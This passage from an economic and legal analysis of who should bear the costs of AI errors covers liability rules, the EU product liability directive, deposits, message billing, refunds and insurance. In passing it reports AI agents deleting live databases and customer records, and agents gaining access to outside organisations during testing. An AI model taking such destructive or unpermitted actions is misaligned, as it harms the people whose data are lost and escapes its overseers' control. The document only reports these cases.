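Operator liability therefore gives the right incentive to check, because whoever decides whether to check pays for all the harm. But the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because it doesn't pay for the harm and customers won't pay more for an improvement in accuracy they can't see. Developer liability gives it a reason to invest. With the values above, total profits after paying for the harm are higher under developer liability once the AI's starting ρ exceeds about 0.65, which means about 83% of its recommendations are right. Below that, the expert's checking is worth more than the developer's investment.

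| Who is liable | Does the expert check? | Does the developer invest? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whenever it is worthwhile | No |
| Developer | Usually too little, sometimes too much | Yes, but less than would be ideal |
| Developer if the expert checked, otherwise operator | Too much, partly to shift the blame | Only if it expects experts to check |
| Nobody | Only to protect their reputation | No |

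As AI improves, the best rule may therefore shift from charging the deployer to charging the developer. In the model, better AI can also make outcomes worse, because experts may stop checking it while checks are still worthwhile.

If customers could see how accurate an AI system was, holding the operator liable would give both operator and developer the right incentives, because the developer could charge more for a better product. Independent tests like those of Artificial Analysis help a little, though a lawyer can't learn from a factual recall score how often a chatbot will invent a case.

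The model also assumes that experts know the odds and pay in full for every harm they are liable for. The lawyer in *Noland* did not know about the risk, and no payment is recorded for most lawyers in the known US cases. In practice, much of the cleanup cost falls in the table's last row, where nobody is liable.

### Lost time as pure economic loss

Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for lost time, because it is usually pure economic loss, meaning lost money or time without injury or property damage. A curl developer who spends three hours disproving an invented crash has no injury or damaged property to sue over. The same is true of a doctor whose appointments run late because a patient trusted a chatbot.

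The usual argument for this rule is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. One careless statement could cost thousands of people small sums, and the total could ruin the speaker, who never dealt with any of them. That is a good reason to protect a person who makes one mistake, but a weaker reason to protect a company whose AI system repeats the same mistake to thousands of customers, because those small losses are the ones the company leaves out when it decides to deploy the system.

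One exception is a contract that requires one side to pay for the other's lost time. A hospital that buys a drafting tool, for example, could demand payment for the hours its clinicians spend on bad drafts. Courts also compensate some people who reasonably relied on a careless statement from someone who owed them a duty of care. Jake Moffatt won damages from Air Canada this way, though none for lost time. Courts can also order a party to a lawsuit to pay for an opponent's work, but most downstream professionals have no judge who could make such an order.

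### The EU's new product liability rules

New rules in the European Union take effect on 9 December 2026, but they leave most lost time uncompensated. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and its manufacturer has to pay for certain kinds of damage from a defect even without being at fault. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Its introductory notes rule out claims for pure economic loss alone and state that information is not itself a product. Applied to cases like those above, the rules work roughly as follows:

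| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A child falls seriously ill after defective software misses a warning sign | Yes | Personal injury |
| A defective AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free | Private data |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer records | No | The company can't claim, and the data are professional |
| A doctor spends ten minutes correcting a chatbot's advice | No | Pure economic loss |
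| A lawyer spends ten hours searching for invented cases | No | Pure economic loss |

Some cleanup costs could still reach the manufacturer indirectly. An injured person can claim medical expenses, and an insurer that has taken over the person's rights by paying those expenses can claim in their place. If defective software caused the child's illness, the company that made it could have to pay for the emergency treatment. But claimants have to prove a defect, which means showing that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and poor performance alone doesn't prove that.

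A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, even if another firm built the agent, and it can't use its terms of service to escape liability to an injured person. Financial losses are treated differently. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses. This puts the cost on the person who decided to use the agent, but a bank customer can't easily know how often the agent makes mistakes.

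The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, so AI products already on sale stay under the old law. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, but with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Delays hurt claimants because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

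A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue under national rules on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume, under certain conditions, that the AI caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022, listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it that October because it had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree.

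The proposal would have made claims easier to prove, but it would not have made lost time a recognised harm everywhere. It might have helped more in France, where the general rule on fault covers financial loss, than in Germany, where the general rule usually does not.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, in a debate on 22 October 2026, a leading Socialist called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates AI systems and allows fines, but doesn't give injured people compensation. The renewed interest comes largely from incidents in which AI agents gained access to outside organisations during testing, as Jahangir (2026) discusses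 with two guests in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A law written for those incidents could easily fail to cover the hours that a court or a clinic loses to wrong AI answers.

### Deposits and entry fees

The sender pays a deposit before the recipient does any work, and the recipient returns it if the submission is worth reading. For curl, a deposit of just over $5 would have eliminated the average gain from a careless report in the earlier example.

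A larger deposit could pay for the checking as well. Each false report took curl's team at least an hour and a half, which costs $75 at an assumed $50 an hour. With a $75 deposit and the $500 minimum reward, a researcher who is right 40% of the time would still gain an average of $155 per report (0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $75). The deposit therefore discourages careless senders much more than competent ones.

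A deposit works only while good reports earn money. Now that curl has ended its rewards, people would be risking $75 to do the project a favour. The project would also keep the money from reports it rejected, so senders would need someone neutral to appeal to. Handling the payments would take time too, which is partly why Stenberg decided against a fee.

A flat entry fee is simpler because nobody has to judge the submission, but careful and careless senders pay the same. In US federal courts, for example, the fee to open a case doesn't depend on how many citations are false. Judges can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, which is fair but removes its deterrent effect for many self-represented litigants.

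### Paying the recipient

Some US clinics now charge for answering patients' messages. Insurers will pay if the reply involves medical decision-making and takes the clinician at least five minutes over seven days, and the patient may owe part of the bill. The charge pays for the clinician's time whether the patient's worry came from a chatbot or a real symptom, so nobody has to establish which it was.

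UCSF Health began billing for some patient messages in November 2021 and warned patients before they sent a message that they might be charged. *Changes in Secure Messaging After Implementation of Billing E-Visits by Demographic Group* (Holmgren, Grouse and colleagues, 2024) found that weekly messages fell 2.0%, from about 59,600 to 58,400, which could have been chance. Messages fell 10.3% among patients aged 18 to 49 and 14.4% in a group made up mainly of people who pay for their own care, but rose among patients over 65. Clinicians charged for only about 2% of message threads, according to *Number of MyChart messages drops after hospitals start billing for them* in Becker's Hospital Review.

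The Mayo Clinic saw a larger fall after it began billing for messages in August 2023. Over six months, message threads fell by 8.8%, from about 1.81 million to 1.65 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient message billing cut provider workload, but not ED visits*. The clinic billed for 5,183 threads, or 0.3%. The drop was roughly 31 threads for every bill, so if billing caused it, the warning of a possible charge probably deterred more messages than the bills themselves.

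Both studies compared messages before and after the change, and neither included a comparison group of patients who faced no charge, so other changes may explain part of either result. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems charged for MyChart messages* reports no such fall at two other health systems. Messages rose 5% in a year at Novant Health in North Carolina and did not change meaningfully at UW Medicine in Seattle. But the number of patients enrolled at Novant had grown by 37% since it began billing, so each patient may well have written less.

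Dorn and Norden (2023), two physician executives, wrote in *Can generative artificial intelligence help clinicians better manage patient messages?* that charging for messages brings in very little, but researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *More health systems are billing for electronic patient-provider messages* saw a potential long-term source of income. The Mayo figures support Dorn and Norden. Even at an assumed $50 per bill, 5,183 bills would raise about $260,000, or 16 cents for every thread the clinic received.

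Billing patients is also a poor way to charge for chatbot errors. The five-minute minimum excludes quick corrections, and the developer pays nothing. The patient chose the chatbot, but a frightened patient who is wrong about a symptom should write to a doctor. KFF Health News' *As More Patients Email Doctors, Health Systems Start Charging Fees* reports concern that charges will discourage people on low incomes from writing. At Mayo, patients who sent messages were no more likely than others to need emergency care within seven days. That is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about patients who decided not to write.

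### Prices, refunds and insurance

A vendor that earns money only for correct results has a reason to reduce errors. When Intercom launched its support agent, Fin, in 2023, it charged only for conversations the agent resolved, at $0.99 each. But it is hard to decide what counts as resolved. Intercom counted a conversation if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help. A customer who believes a refund rule the agent invented will probably leave satisfied, so the vendor would be paid for one of the worst kinds of error. A safer arrangement would have an independent reviewer judge a random sample of conversations and reduce the vendor's payment according to the error rate.

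A refund makes the deployer pay for errors, but only after the work is delivered, and the money goes to the client. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000 because its report on the welfare system cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who found the errors, had no contract with Deloitte and no claim to the refund. A refund is also normally limited to the price of the work, even if the client has lost far more by acting on bad advice.

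With insurance, the deployer pays for errors in advance, through the premium. An insurer that expects to pay for a chatbot's errors has good reason to test it and charge more for a bad one, so the deployer could see the cost of those errors in the price. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling such cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But liability insurance covers only what the deployer would have to pay, so if outsiders can't claim for their lost hours, the premium won't include them. Insurance may also make a deployer less careful, unless the premium rises after claims.

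### Charges between departments

Without any change in the law, a company's management can charge the team that runs an AI support agent for each hour that other staff spend repairing its errors, using the repair times on support tickets. The same would work for the junior employee whose chatbot saved $45 of time and cost a manager $70. If the employee's department had to pay the $70, its head would soon want to know why the reports needed so much repair.

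The charge should apply to all poor work, whether or not AI produced it, because colleagues often can't tell and would otherwise argue about it. It is best kept for large or repeated repairs, since recording every ten-minute correction would waste time. The charge could discourage people from asking another department for help, and few employees will bill their own boss's department.

### Where charging can do harm

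AI systems that make mistakes can still be worth having, especially for people who would otherwise get no help. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer may do better with a chatbot that is usually right than with nothing. The earlier calculation includes the company's savings and outsiders' losses but not the benefits to users, so a charge based on it could eliminate a useful service.

Who pays also matters. Suppose 100,000 people without lawyers use a legal chatbot, one in a hundred files a fabricated citation, and each of those filings costs the other side $2,000. If the developer paid, it could cover the cost by charging every user $20. If the filers paid, 1,000 people would each owe $2,000, and many couldn't afford it. But a developer that has to pay might block legal questions altogether, and filers who pay nothing have less reason to check their citations. A fair compromise would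 charge the developer most of the cost and the filer a small amount based on income.

Charges can also cost more to run than they recover. In the support example, a $30 charge on 300 errors raises $9,000 a month. If a reviewer on $30 an hour needs five minutes per conversation, reviewing all 6,000 costs $15,000. Reviewing a random sample of 200 costs $500, and the company can pay according to the sample's error rate. One month's sample would be imprecise, since ten errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 9%. A year of samples would estimate the rate to within about one percentage point.

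The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally charge whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For AI errors, that party differs from case to case:

| Error | Cheap way to prevent it | Who can do it | Suitable charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case in a lawyer's brief | Look up each case before filing | The lawyer (user) | Order to pay the opponent's costs |
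| Invented refund rule | Give the agent the real policy and test it | The company (deployer) | Liability to customers |
| Deleted live database | Limit the agent's access and keep separate backups | The deployer and its data host | Terms in their contract |
| Dangerous advice to a patient | Make the chatbot more accurate, or have it decline | The developer | Liability for injury |
| False security report | Reproduce the flaw before reporting it | The sender (user) | Refundable deposit |

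Charging only the party in the third column is too simple when several people could have prevented the error, as with PocketOS. De Chiara and colleagues find that splitting liability between operator and developer gives each some reason to be careful, but less than if it bore the whole loss.

Sometimes the parties can settle the matter without a charge. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, the people affected would agree on the least wasteful arrangement, whichever side the law made responsible. For example, two law firms that often oppose each other could agree to exchange copies of every decision they cite. Each would spend a few minutes attaching documents and save the other hours of searching. This would work because only two firms are involved, they know each other, and either can retaliate if the other stops cooperating.

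Those conditions hold between curl and Anthropic, whose scanning programme curl joined voluntarily and can leave. curl's developers could ask for fewer trivial findings, a working demonstration of each finding, or payment for their time, and Anthropic would have to offer enough to keep them in the programme. Few of the conditions hold between curl and the thousands of strangers who might send it a report, or between a law firm and a self-represented litigant it will never meet again.
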